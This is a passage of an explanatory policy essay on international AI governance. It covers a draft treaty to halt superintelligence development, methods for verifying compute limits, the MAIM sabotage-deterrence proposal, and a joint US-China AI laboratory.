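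The choice depends largely on how hard alignment is. Amodei believes companies can build AI safely if they take enough care, so he wants time for work he expects to succeed. Scher and colleagues think alignment research is at an early stage, nobody knows how to align a superintelligence, and even a five-year pause might be too short. If they are right, pacing would delay a disaster by a year or two. But the treaty could needlessly deny people the benefits of better AI for decades if Amodei is right.

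The designs also differ in what participants would give up. Scher and colleagues admit that the United States would lose its technological lead under their treaty. A leading company that slows down along with its competitors, by contrast, keeps its place. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) notes that Anthropic is winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and doubts that the industry should regulate itself. That is a good reason for governments to set the pace, as Amodei's proposed law would require, but not a reason to reject pacing, because a rule that benefits the leader can still make everyone safer.

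### Would a limit freeze the existing order?

China has the most obvious reason to object to a limit, because the United States is ahead. How much a limit favors the leader depends on the kind of limit. Suppose one country has AI at level 100 and the other at level 80, and each gains 20 levels a year, so the second is a year behind. If both halve their speed, the gap is still 20 levels, but the second country is now two years behind. If they instead agree on a ceiling of 120, the leader reaches it after one year and the other catches up a year later. The country that is behind should therefore prefer a common ceiling, while the leader should prefer a common speed limit.

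The draft treaty does not fit either case neatly. It sets the same ceiling on new training for everyone, but that ceiling is far below what was used to train the best existing models, which their owners could keep. Chinese companies would remain a few months behind for as long as the treaty lasted. They would also start with far less computing power for running models, although they could buy more.

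The best reply is that a small lead is much less dangerous when it can't grow, because a state held to a lead of a few months is unlikely to dominate anyone. So a follower should accept a freeze on development if it expects to fall further behind, and refuse if it expects to overtake. Chinese leaders apparently expect to overtake the United States. But if Huawei falls further behind Nvidia, as Epoch AI thinks it may, China could get worse terms by waiting.

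Even an accepted freeze may not last. Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 as a precedent for numerical limits. It allowed Japan only three fifths of the battleship tonnage of the United States or Britain. Japan accepted this at first, but many of its naval officers resented it. In 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave, and two years later the limits no longer applied to it. An AI treaty would have a better chance of lasting if China's share could rise over time under agreed rules.

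### The benefits people would lose

Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of an illness that doctors learned to cure a few years later, so he knows the harm a delay can do. Scher and colleagues reply that people could keep using today's AI and develop specialized medical systems. That would preserve some of the benefits, but perhaps not the discoveries that need a more capable general model.

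Whether a delay would save lives on balance depends on how much it would reduce the risk of extinction. About 60 million people die each year. If more advanced AI would save a tenth of them, a two-year delay would lead to 12 million deaths and a 20-year delay to 120 million. Extinction would kill about 8 billion people. By this rough calculation, the two-year delay would be expected to save more lives than it lost if it cut the chance of extinction by more than 0.15 percentage points, and the 20-year delay if it cut the chance by more than 1.5 points. Someone who puts the risk at 10 percent and expects the treaty to remove most of it should therefore accept even the 20-year halt, while someone who puts the risk at 1 percent should reject it unless they also count the future generations that extinction would prevent.

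### Secret projects

A secret project threatens the treaty more than it threatens pacing, because a cheater could advance while everyone else had stopped. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could find data centers with as few as 10,000 H100 chips. They are unsure about data centers with 1,000, and think those with fewer than 100 could be quite difficult to find.

On the treaty proposal's own assumptions, a hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s could reach the banned level of 10²⁴ operations in about twelve days and perform about thirty times that number in a year. Even a year's computation is probably too little to train a model from scratch that would beat the best existing ones. But a cheater could further train a powerful open-weight model, and better algorithms would make the same cluster more dangerous every year. The treaty's research restrictions are meant to prevent this, but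 they are its hardest part to enforce, because a few people with ordinary computers could work on a new algorithm.

The treaty that Scher and colleagues propose would rely on intelligence agencies, inspections and protected whistleblowers to find secret projects. They estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers and that a few hundred matter most, so a government would notice if many of them disappeared into a secret program. They do not claim that this would always work. Leaders might have to decide whether a hidden project was dangerous enough to justify abandoning the treaty and building superintelligence themselves.

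### Power in the hands of two governments

The Executive Council would have a great deal of power over countries that are not on it. Council members could invite other governments to discussions, but they alone would decide, and they could amend the treaty for every country in it without the others' ratification. India or France could find itself under tighter limits that it had never approved, and if it left the treaty, it would have to give up its large AI clusters.

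At home, governments would gain new reasons to watch researchers and punish them for publishing. Scher and colleagues accept that officials could abuse these powers, but think the present course is worse because a private company might build superintelligence first, and between one and ten people might then control it. To limit abuse, they propose defining the powers narrowly, making their use public and sharing control among several countries. They would also let more states join the council if the United States and China both agreed to each new member.

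The United States and China would gain most of their influence at the end of the halt. One condition for lifting the restrictions might be a single, globally monitored project to develop advanced AI, and the two countries would then decide when it began and on what terms. The treaty would stop either of them from dominating the world through superintelligence during the halt, but afterwards they could build a superintelligence together, and everyone else would have to accept the result. Other countries could reasonably refuse to join the treaty unless they had a vote on ending the halt.

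## How compliance could be verified

Neither government is likely to hold back for long on the strength of the other's promise. Whether the race is a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma, each needs to know what its rival is really doing. To enforce a limit on training, inspectors would have to answer three questions:

1. Where are the AI chips?
2. What are the chips doing?
3. When a developer declares a training run, is the declaration true?

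Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, reviewed dozens of ways to verify such agreements. (Scher later helped write the draft treaty against superintelligence.) They assumed the cheater would be a government willing to spend billions of dollars on a forbidden project and perhaps billions more on hiding it. Verification should make cheating much harder for such a government, for example by making a secret training run take over a hundred times as long. Most of the technical methods still needed years of development, but Scher and Thiergart thought governments could verify many agreements at short notice if they let inspectors into their data centers.

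### How many chips a forbidden run needs

An Nvidia H100 chip can in theory perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, but a real training run gets perhaps 40 percent of that, or 4 × 10¹⁴. At that speed, a run of 10²⁶ operations (FLOP) takes about 2.9 million chip-days, so a developer would need some 32,000 chips to finish in 90 days. A run of 10²⁴, the ceiling in the draft treaty, would need about 320 chips to finish in the same time.

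| | 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days | 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| H100 chips | 32,000 | 320 |
| Cost of the chips at 2025 prices | $1 billion | $10 million |
| Electricity | 32 to 39 megawatts | about a third of a megawatt |
| American homes using as much power | 35,000 | 350 |

(The draft treaty's own estimates assume the full theoretical speed. At the lower speed, the hidden cluster of 1,000 chips that could reach 10²⁴ in twelve days would take about a month.)

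A large AI project is hard to hide, mainly because its data center gives off so much heat. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how easily outsiders could find data centers of different sizes. A data center with 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large chillers that look out of place on such a small building. With 1,000 chips, the cooling equipment resembles that of a hospital or supermarket. A hundred chips fit inside a shipping container. In one test the paper cites, a program that searched satellite images for data centers found every one above 10 megawatts and missed all four below.

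A single site with 32,000 chips would therefore be about three times the minimum size that satellites can reliably find, while a site with 320 would be far too small. That minimum is uncertain because it comes from one piece of public research, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. But Koopmanschap and Barten think that nobody could entirely rule out a site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips if a government was hiding it.

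Better algorithms make a fixed threshold less useful every year. At the threefold annual improvement cited for the draft treaty, a model that needs 32,000 chips to train today would need 320 in a little over four years. To keep the same capability out of reach, governments would have to cut the threshold by two thirds every year. Chips also do about 1.6 times as much work per watt each year, so the two improvements together cut the electricity needed for a given capability almost fivefold a year. After three years, a project that now needs more than 30 megawatts would need about a third of a megawatt. If AI is already speeding up AI research, as Amodei says, governments may have less time than this.

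If training were spread over many sites, inspectors could no longer ignore a building because it was too small for a large run. If 100 sites shared the run in the table, each would need only a few hundred chips. Google has already trained its Gemini models across several data centers. Scher and Thiergart imagine 100,000 chips divided among 20 sites, at a cost perhaps 30 percent higher than in one place, which a determined government could afford. The rule itself would still work, because a run of 10²⁶ breaks a limit of 10²⁵ wherever the chips are.

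A low threshold is therefore much harder to enforce than a high one. Scher and Thiergart conclude that governments should focus on tracking chips rather than searching for buildings.

### Finding the chips

The basic tool is a register in which owners would report how many AI chips they have and where, and record any sale or move. Inspectors would visit the declared sites, check the serial numbers of a random sample, and install cameras and guard the gates so that no chips could leave unnoticed. American and Soviet inspectors guarded the gates of each other's missile factories in much the same way under the 1987 treaty. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as ready to use now, but notes that it takes a lot of labor and cannot be continuous.

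New chips would be fairly easy to register because the supply chain is narrow. It depends on the Taiwanese foundry TSMC, the only three makers of the fast memory that advanced processors need, and ASML in the Netherlands, the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines. Inspectors at a few factories could track each chip from the day it was made.

Existing chips are the bigger difficulty. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. They think investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. That would be enough for about thirty runs of 10²⁶ at once. Even a 99 percent complete register would miss about 200,000 chips, enough for six such runs or more than 600 runs of 10²⁴. Knowing a chip's owner also doesn't reveal its location, and the sites in Epoch AI's public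 catalog of large data centers hold only 15 percent of the total.

Electricity records can help inspectors decide where to look. A data center uses nearly the same amount of power day and night, unlike most offices and shops. But aluminum smelters, hospitals and cryptocurrency mines also use power around the clock, so the records alone cannot prove that a building contains AI chips.

A chip could also help prove its location. Trusted servers would send it a signal and time the reply. A signal in an optical fiber covers about 200 kilometers in a thousandth of a second, so a chip that replies within two thousandths must be within about 200 kilometers of the server. Each chip would need a secret digital key to prove its identity, and Scher and Thiergart doubted that existing chips could protect their keys against a capable government.

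This method may first be used to enforce American export controls. *Tracking AI Chips*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, describes location checks as a key proposal for doing so. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) calls the timing method novel and describes video inspections and auditor-directed remote tours as relatively well established. It suggests that using such methods on exports would be a good way to test them for a later treaty. China would then have to accept the method as neutral even though Americans had developed it to keep chips away from China.

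### Telling what the chips are doing

Chips do arithmetic whether they are used to train a new model or to answer users' questions, so inspectors need indirect evidence to tell the two uses apart.

The most useful difference between training a model and running it is how the chips are connected. A large training run links thousands of chips that constantly exchange data, while a few dozen or a few hundred can run a finished model. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest dividing a data center into groups of perhaps 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The slow connections could carry text to and from users but not the data that chips exchange during a large training run. Inspectors could check the cables without seeing any code, and companies already have most of the necessary equipment. But the limits could be too strict for services that handle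 images or video, and they would no longer prevent large training runs if developers found ways to train with much less communication.

Inspectors could also measure electricity use and network traffic. Researchers have identified different kinds of computing this way, but only when nobody was trying to mislead them. To make the method more reliable, Scher and Thiergart propose letting inspectors briefly read the code while the company runs its normal, permitted work. The inspectors would record the pattern of electricity use and traffic, then watch only for departures from it. They would need to read the code again after each major change in the work.

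A more ambitious idea is to seal a small secure processor in a box with each AI chip. The processor could count operations, save samples of the chip's memory, or block the chip from running without a current license. Opening the box would disable the chip. Governments could change the rules later without replacing the hardware, but each would have to be sure that the other had not hidden a flaw in the device.

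None of these methods has to account for every chip at every moment. Suppose a data center has 100,000 chips and inspectors want to know whether it performed a forbidden run of 10²⁶ operations in the past 90 days. The data center had 9 million chip-days available, and the run would need 2.9 million. If inspectors can confirm that at least 68 percent of the chip-days went to permitted work, too few remain for the run. To rule out a run of 10²⁴ operations there, they would have to account for 99.7 percent. Such precision may not be possible, because chips often repeat calculations to save memory. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a run declared at 10²⁵ operations that actually took 1.5 × 10²⁵.

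### Checking a declared run

To prove what it had trained, a developer could keep a record of the run, including the training data, the settings and copies of the model saved along the way. Inspectors would choose a few stretches of the run at random, repeat the training from the saved copy at the start of each, and check whether the result matched the next saved copy.

Inspectors can check a developer's record of a run by repeating randomly chosen stretches, which takes much less computing than repeating the whole run. If 1 percent of the stretches are false and inspectors check 300, they have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. If only 0.1 percent are false, they need about 3,000 checks for the same chance. The number of checks needed depends on how much of the record is false and hardly at all on the length of the run. This method shows that the declared work took place, but not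 that the developer did no other work, so inspectors would still have to account for the remaining chip time.

Inspectors would also need to know that the developer had not written a different record afterwards. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes placing network taps on every data cable between the chips and the outside world. The taps would compute a hash of everything that passed, which is a short code that changes if the data changes but can't be used to reconstruct it. The inspectors would receive only the hashes while the developer kept the data. They could later demand the data behind any hash and have it checked in a sealed facility.

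Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* explains how two hostile governments could use such a facility. Neither would trust a processor made by the other, so each would repeat the security-critical calculations on its own equipment and compare the results. The facility would release only an answer in a form agreed beforehand, such as confirmation that the company had run an approved model. Cankaya wants equipment that fits existing data centers and costs less than 10 percent of the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1 percent. Guards and cameras would still be essential, because the taps are useful only if they are on the right cables.

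The facility would also produce false alarms, about one a day if it checked a million pieces of work daily and wrongly flagged one in a million. Treating each alarm as a breach would soon destroy the agreement, but a government that could dismiss every alarm as a fault could cheat with little risk. Cankaya therefore wants the two sides to agree in advance on how an investigation would proceed and how much each side would have to disclose at each stage.

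Similar checks could confirm that a company is using the same model it submitted for safety tests. Some chips already have a protected area that runs only approved code and keeps the data hidden, although this protection may not withstand an attack by a government. Even a secure test has limited value if researchers don't know what to test for or how to bring out everything a model can do.

### What people know

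Informants can reveal things that no device measures, such as a plan to break the agreement next year. Scher and Thiergart expect protected whistleblowers and interviews with staff to work well. Spies and intercepted messages could provide further evidence. Informants are more likely to expose a project with 32,000 chips than one with 320, because the larger project needs far more builders, suppliers, technicians and researchers, any of whom might talk.

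Verification that relies on whistleblowers and spies may work better in some countries than in others. A Chinese engineer who told foreigners about a secret state project would risk an espionage charge. An American who revealed a classified project could also go to prison, but would have a freer press to turn to. A government that learned of a breach from a spy might also be unable to show its evidence without exposing the source. An informant's report is therefore most useful when it leads to an inspection that other countries can observe.

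### Trials and money in 2026

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". According to Fortune (2026), they said the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to slow AI deliberately and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reports that Sam Altman had talked with the White House about building such tools. Neither the letter nor the talks provided funding for this work.

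The trials are very small. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the hardware engineering firm Amodo, describes a pilot the firm is building on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips. The pilot combines network taps with re-running declared work. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a trial on 16 H100s at a government-funded European research institute.

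Lucid's equipment is meant to verify where the chips are, how the operator is using them and which model is loaded on them. It should detect any unauthorized movement of the chips and estimate the amount of computation from electricity use to within 10 percent. The institute decides how to attack the equipment and does not show Lucid its plans. It will publish the results even if the equipment fails. This is more convincing than a company testing its own product, but the project runs for 18 months and no results are out yet.

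Even if it succeeds, it will involve only 16 chips, one two-thousandth of the number in the 10²⁶ example. Lucid Computing says that its system is "not a treaty-grade verification stack" and that nobody has worked out how to extend it to a hundred thousand chips. It also cites a review by Amodo that rated progress on physical security and on secure servers for re-running work as not on track. Lucid offers researchers an even smaller site, a single cabinet in Sunnyvale, California, where they can test power, network and physical checks.

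Researchers from China and the West have at least begun to work on the problem together. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (November 2026), Shih, Song and colleagues discuss how to turn broad promises into specific claims that the other side can check. They distinguish methods based on oversight, proof and infrastructure, and say that finding arrangements both countries could accept will take more research and testing, as well as talks with officials and companies. So the two governments could start counting chips quickly if they wanted to, but they could not yet rely on a private, automatic check of what those chips were doing.

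### What an inspection gives away

The checks that most reassure a rival also tend to expose the most information about the country being checked. The development times in the table below are Scher and Thiergart's estimates from late 2024.

| Method | What the inspecting side learns | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Register and inspections | Where the chips are, how many there are and who owns them | Could begin now |
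| Satellites | What buildings look like from above | In use, with no permission needed |
| Electricity records | How much power each site uses | Records exist, but the host must share them |
| Timing of replies | The rough location of each chip | Two to four years |
| Connection limits | How the chips are wired together | Less than a year |
| Power and traffic patterns | The kind of work, and some code at the start | Less than two years |
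| Devices attached to chips | Whatever both sides agree to let the device report | Two to five years |
| Network taps and re-running | Ideally, only whether a declaration is true | Small pilots |
| Whistleblowers and spies | Potentially anything | In use |

Even a simple count is risky, because a register of every large data center would also be a useful list of targets in a war. The greatest danger is that an inspector could steal a model or the method for training it. A single theft could erase an American lead of a few months. Scher and colleagues admit that sensitive information could leak under their treaty, particularly since inspectors would at first need continuous physical access to the chips.

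Even without better technology, governments could reduce the risk that inspections expose secrets. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors who see code could live at the site for a time and have little contact with home. If AI is advancing quickly, what they know may be obsolete within months or a couple of years. Scher and Thiergart also advise against putting AI data centers inside secret military facilities, where no government would want foreign inspectors.

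Inspectors could report only whether a company had stayed below the limit. This may also be safer for both sides, because Armstrong and colleagues found that knowing a rival's exact capability can make a race more dangerous.

A government that insists on keeping all its secrets would have to wait for the sealed facilities and secure devices, and AI might become dangerous before they are ready. To get an agreement now, it would have to accept more intrusion. The better choice depends on how soon it expects AI to become dangerous and how much of its lead it expects to lose to spies anyway.

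### When most of the chips are American

Inspection would not burden both countries equally. In one scenario that Scher and Thiergart describe, the United States has about 80 percent of the world's AI chips, and an American company working with the government develops an AI that can do almost any job a person can do remotely. China fears that the Americans will use it to build superintelligence and threatens war. To avoid war, the two governments agree to let China verify that American AI development is moving slowly. Because China has so few chips, inspectors do most of their work in the United States. China might also receive the previous generation of American models or a share of the economic gains.

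Even if both countries accepted identical rules, inspectors would have roughly seven times as much computing power to check in the United States as in China. American companies also have more valuable secrets. Dodge and Hochberg, who expect China to cheat, would see this as the worst possible bargain, because Chinese officials would be inside American laboratories while Americans would have little to inspect in return.

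The United States would still need to inspect China. Epoch AI's median estimate is that the chips smuggled into China through 2025 could support about 20 simultaneous training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP, and even accurate export records would probably omit most of these chips. China would have to declare them, and so admit that its companies had them, while the United States would probably have to promise not to punish the owners. Without that promise, the chip register would have its largest gaps in China, the country Americans most want to check.

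One-sided inspection would be more attractive to an American government that had already decided to slow down for its own safety than to one that had no intention of slowing down, which would see it as a humiliation. A government that was slowing down would want China to know, since a rival that cannot see the slowdown may keep racing or prepare to attack. Because it would be giving up speed anyway, the main drawback of inspection would be the risk of theft. Washington could limit that risk by starting with chip counts and connection limits, which reveal no code.

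## Threatened sabotage and joint development as substitutes for a treaty

Washington and Beijing may never agree to the revealing inspections that a treaty limiting AI would require. Two proposals for preventing dominance do not depend on such a treaty. In the first, each power threatens to sabotage the other's bid for dominance. In the second, the two powers build the most advanced AI together, so that neither gains anything by racing.

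### How the threat is supposed to work

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, March 2025) proposed the threat of sabotage as a substitute for a treaty and called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organization. Eric Schmidt once ran Google, and Alexandr Wang then headed Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI companies.

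The argument for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) starts with a state that sees a rival pulling far ahead. If the rival builds a superintelligence, the state may lose its independence, or everyone may die if the rival loses control of it, so the state has good reason not to wait. It watches the rival's AI projects and tries to disrupt any that looks like a bid for dominance, at first covertly, then with open cyberattacks, and as a last resort with strikes on data centers. The rival expects that a bid would lose it an expensive project and perhaps start a war, so it never makes one. The same reasoning applies in the other direction, so both sides slow down. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum therefore treat MAIM as an alternative to racing.

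MAIM's name recalls mutual assured destruction, but a nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas a state under MAIM threatens to sabotage a project before it is finished.

Hendrycks and colleagues expect MAIM to emerge whether or not anyone advises it, and they recommend ways for governments to make it less dangerous. Governments would tell each other which projects they could not tolerate, start with mild sabotage and escalate in steps, avoid hardening their AI projects against attack, and accept inspections. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a shorter version of the argument in TIME, makes the arrangement sound less mutual. It describes MAIM as "designed to maintain strategic advantage" and calls for the United States to expand its capacity for cyberattacks. A Chinese official could fairly conclude that only China's projects were meant to be sabotaged.

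David Abecassis, who later helped write the draft treaty against superintelligence, tested the proposal against the theory of deterrence in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025). Applied to AI, his checklist says that a threat of sabotage will work only if:

1. nobody can reach superintelligence without crossing a red line, the point at which the other side will act;
2. the other side can tell when somebody crosses it;
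3. both sides know where it is;
4. the threatening state is able to stop the project;
5. it is willing to do so despite the cost to itself;
6. the harm it threatens outweighs what the project might gain;
7. the threatened government weighs costs and benefits at all.

The seventh condition is the easiest for MAIM to meet, since most governments are reluctant to risk losing a huge investment and getting into a war. The other conditions are hard for MAIM to meet.

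### Where the line is and who can see it

Hendrycks has suggested drawing the line at fully automated AI research, in which thousands of AIs design their successors with no people involved. He thinks this would take months to produce a superintelligence, which would give a rival time to detect and disrupt the research.

Abecassis replies that this is about as late as a state could react, and that some researchers expect the process to go too fast for anyone to respond. The process also has no clear beginning. AI does a little more of the research each year, so a government could approach the line in steps too small to justify an attack. Events since he wrote support him. By Amodei's account, AI is already speeding up its own development, yet China has not publicly threatened sabotage in response.

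Telling whether a rival has crossed the line is no easier. Developers cannot predict how good their next model will be at a given task, and users often find ways to improve a model's performance after training. A foreign government has to judge the same things through spies. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) makes this the central objection to MAIM. Hendrycks and colleagues answer that a state can use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. Abecassis calls this circular, because the threat is credible only if the state can already tell when the line has been crossed, and it can tell only if it has already used the threat to obtain inspections. To avoid this circularity, a state would have to threaten something unrelated to dangerous AI, which looks a lot like blackmail.

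Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that deterrence does not need precise red lines. American generals have said they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has used a cyberattack to take down the American power grid. They add that if all other communication failed, the rival would learn from an early act of sabotage that it had gone too far.

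The power grid is a weaker example than it looks. A vague threat can work when everyone can see that the forbidden act has taken place, as they can with a blackout. With AI, the two governments could disagree about both the threshold and whether anything had happened.

Abecassis would draw the line for sabotage much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centers. These are things a rival can count. But the threat would then also hold back a good deal of useful AI. It would impose much the same limit as the draft treaty, without a signed agreement.

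### Whether sabotage would work, and who would dare

Abecassis doubts that sabotage could do more than delay a determined state. Developers watch a training run closely and can restart it from a saved copy. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of those it could have reached. In war games about superintelligence, he has often seen the American and Chinese teams sabotage each other's projects, but both projects continued at a slower pace.

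In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr repeats an objection he made earlier with RAND colleagues Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller. They argued that neither country could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja think present-day AI is much more fragile. It needs enormous data centers that are hard to put underground, its supply chain has several points where a government could block it for months or years, and most laboratories have poor security.

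A delay might be enough, though, because the American lead is so short. Suppose sabotage delays the leader by six months while its rival keeps working. A leader that was three months ahead would then be three months behind, while an eight-month lead would shrink to two. But if the leader retaliates and delays the rival by six months too, the gap returns to what it was. Hendrycks and Khoja would still see some benefit, since a state that insists on racing would have to spend money on protection and might choose less alarming methods of research.

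A government's willingness to sabotage a rival's AI project is harder to judge than its ability to do so. Suppose the government thinks the project has a 20 percent chance of leading to the government's own subjugation, that sabotage would halve that chance, and that nuclear war would be as bad as subjugation. Sabotage would then lower the risk of subjugation by ten percentage points, so it makes sense only if it carries less than a 10 percent risk of nuclear war. The rival can make sabotage less worthwhile by threatening to retaliate, which raises the risk of war, or by protecting its data centers, which makes sabotage less effective.

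Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, point out that the United States could do both, and also hide its progress so that China would not know where or when to strike. The United States declared in 2018 that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with a nuclear strike. Combining these measures is risky, but it keeps open the chance of an outright American victory, and Wildeford and Delaney do not think it is obviously riskier than MAIM without agreed red lines. So the leading power can refuse its role under MAIM. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that if AI projects became resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, rivals could threaten them only with missiles, which would be dangerously unstable.

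Wildeford and Delaney also list features of nuclear deterrence that MAIM lacks. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, the victim knows who launched it, and enough of the victim's weapons will survive to strike back. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that this is the wrong comparison because MAIM does not depend on retaliation, and sabotage can ruin a project even if nobody learns who was responsible. They compare MAIM with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program.

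Their answer is right about the logic but creates two problems. Unlike Iran, China and the United States have many nuclear weapons with which to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja also want early sabotage to serve as a warning, but anonymous sabotage is hard to interpret. The victim might blame a criminal gang or the wrong country, or mistake the warning for the start of a war.

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr also called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive", according to Hendrycks and Khoja, who reply that this confuses self-defense with aggression. In their view, the state that seeks total dominance is the one doing the coercing. Their reply is fair if the project really is a bid for dominance, but the same data center might also be there to design medicines, and its owner will certainly claim that it is.

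### How likely it is

In a later essay, *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney, one of the two critics, estimates the probability of each step in the argument. He gives a 70 percent chance that China will expect to be almost powerless if the United States alone builds superintelligence. If China does expect this, he gives a 60 percent chance that it will delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage, and then another 60 percent chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. The chance of all three is about 25 percent, and it would be only 51 percent even if each step were 80 percent likely. Military planners could not ignore a one in four chance, but it is far too low for anyone to rely on MAIM to prevent dominance.

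Delaney's first step could fail because superintelligence may not bring dominance. In an August report, CNAS (2026), a Washington research institute, argues that a state with AGI would still have to turn it into wealth and military power at a reasonable cost, and that this might sometimes be unworkable. China might also hope to copy or steal whatever the Americans built. One defender of MAIM, commenting on Wildeford and Delaney's essay, counts theft as a kind of sabotage because it closes the gap between the two sides, and theft is the kind least likely to start a war.

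In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper, Burdette and Demelash (2025) examined three ways fear of AGI might lead to war. They found that the probability of war was low in absolute terms, but that a state was more likely to go to war to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. This poses a difficulty for MAIM, which is mostly about the state that is behind. A state that already has AGI would have a better idea of what it stood to lose, and might have better weapons. The threat of sabotage would do little to restrain it, because its bid for AGI would already have succeeded.

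Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, discussed a revised version of the paper, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, in his newsletter, Import AI (2025). He took from it that the race makes war more likely if people believe in powerful AI. If so, experts face an unpleasant choice between explaining the technology to leaders, who may then consider attacking, and keeping them ignorant. MAIM depends on leaders understanding the technology, so Delaney suggests that anyone who prefers MAIM to an American race should want China to worry more about superintelligence. The same worry could make China readier to accept a treaty, which is a reason to have talks under way before the alarm spreads rather than to keep quiet.

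### Staying vulnerable or becoming resilient

In 2026 the RAND critics began to offer alternatives. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, watch each other closely, and keep investing so that neither falls decisively behind. Above all, each would disperse and harden its data centers and prepare its society for attacks that use AI. David Frelinger and Karl Mueller (2026) take a similar position in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They want to deter conflict by making the American AI industry more resilient without disrupting its technical progress.

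Both sides appeal to the Cold War. Hendrycks and colleagues want AI projects to stay vulnerable, as the superpowers' cities did under the treaty limiting missile defenses. Mazarr replies that peace depended instead on weapons that could survive a first strike, so that nobody gained by attacking first. He thinks MAIM does the opposite by making a first strike the normal way to enforce the rules. He and his colleagues had warned of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

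The disagreement stems from different expectations about how AI will improve. Mazarr expects many small advances, arriving unevenly across fields, with years between a discovery and a useful weapon. In that case, no single advance would give either side control of the world, and a country that could absorb shocks would be fairly safe. But if AI starts to automate AI research and a lead of a few months becomes decisive, resilience also protects the leader's AI project. A rival that saw the hardened data centers would assume the leader was seeking dominance. Dispersed chips are also harder for inspectors to count, so Mazarr's strategy could make a later treaty harder to verify.

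MAIM is meant to work without a treaty, but it still needs a good deal of diplomacy. The two governments would have to discuss which projects they considered intolerable and how far they would go to stop them. During an attack on a data center, they would need a way to say that nothing worse was coming. The incident channel they agreed on in September 2026 could carry such a message, but only if the sender was willing to admit responsibility. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that the more stable forms of MAIM include verification and enforcement, and they see sabotage as the pressure that would get wary rivals to agree to them. It could do so, but governments that have just damaged each other's most valuable projects may be unwilling to negotiate.

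### A joint laboratory

Joint development relies on shared gains instead of fear. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, begin with a difference between AI and weapons. A country that builds fewer missiles can spend the money on schools. A country that gives up better AI also gives up cures and wealth, so they considered AI disarmament a nonstarter in April 2025. (By 2026, they were advising Washington to press for a mutual deal on pacing.)

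Copying an AI model costs almost nothing, so a leader that shares its best model lets its rival catch up at once. If both countries always shared, neither could win a race. But a promise to share would not be credible, because a government could hand over its second-best model and keep the best one secret. Goldstein and Salib propose that the two countries jointly own the world's best laboratory. As long as the laboratory stays the best, each country can be sure it has the most capable models.

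They imagine merging a leading company from each country, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, into one called "OpenSeek". Both governments would channel their AI investments into it, so that it could pay the highest salaries and build the world's largest stock of computing power. It would train one base model and adapt it into American and Chinese versions to suit each country's politics and values. The two countries would also divide the computing power for running models roughly equally, because a model is of little use to a country that can run only one copy for every 10,000 its rival runs.

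In a race, a state hurries because each improvement gives it something the other side lacks. If every improvement reaches both sides on the same day, neither hurrying nor cutting back on safety gives a state an advantage over the other. Each country still gets the medicines and the economic growth.

This arrangement depends on nobody outside the joint laboratory having better AI. The laboratory would have to outspend Google, the largest owner of AI chips, or persuade governments to restrain Google. Either partner could also secretly build on the laboratory's latest model, and even a modest improvement would put that partner ahead. One partner's adapted version could also become more capable than the other's, because, as Abecassis notes, developers can improve a model considerably after the main training run. The partners would therefore need to inspect each other, but this would be fairly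 easy because inspectors would mainly be looking for projects large enough to rival the world's biggest laboratory.

The equal division of computing power may be the hardest term for Washington to accept. If it covered all the computing power in both countries, the American share of recent world supply would fall from 72 to 41 percent, and China's would rise from 10 to 41 percent. If it covered only the laboratory's own computers, American companies would keep their advantage, and China would have much less reason to feel secure. The partners could instead divide new chips in China's favor for some years, but the United States would have to abandon its export controls.

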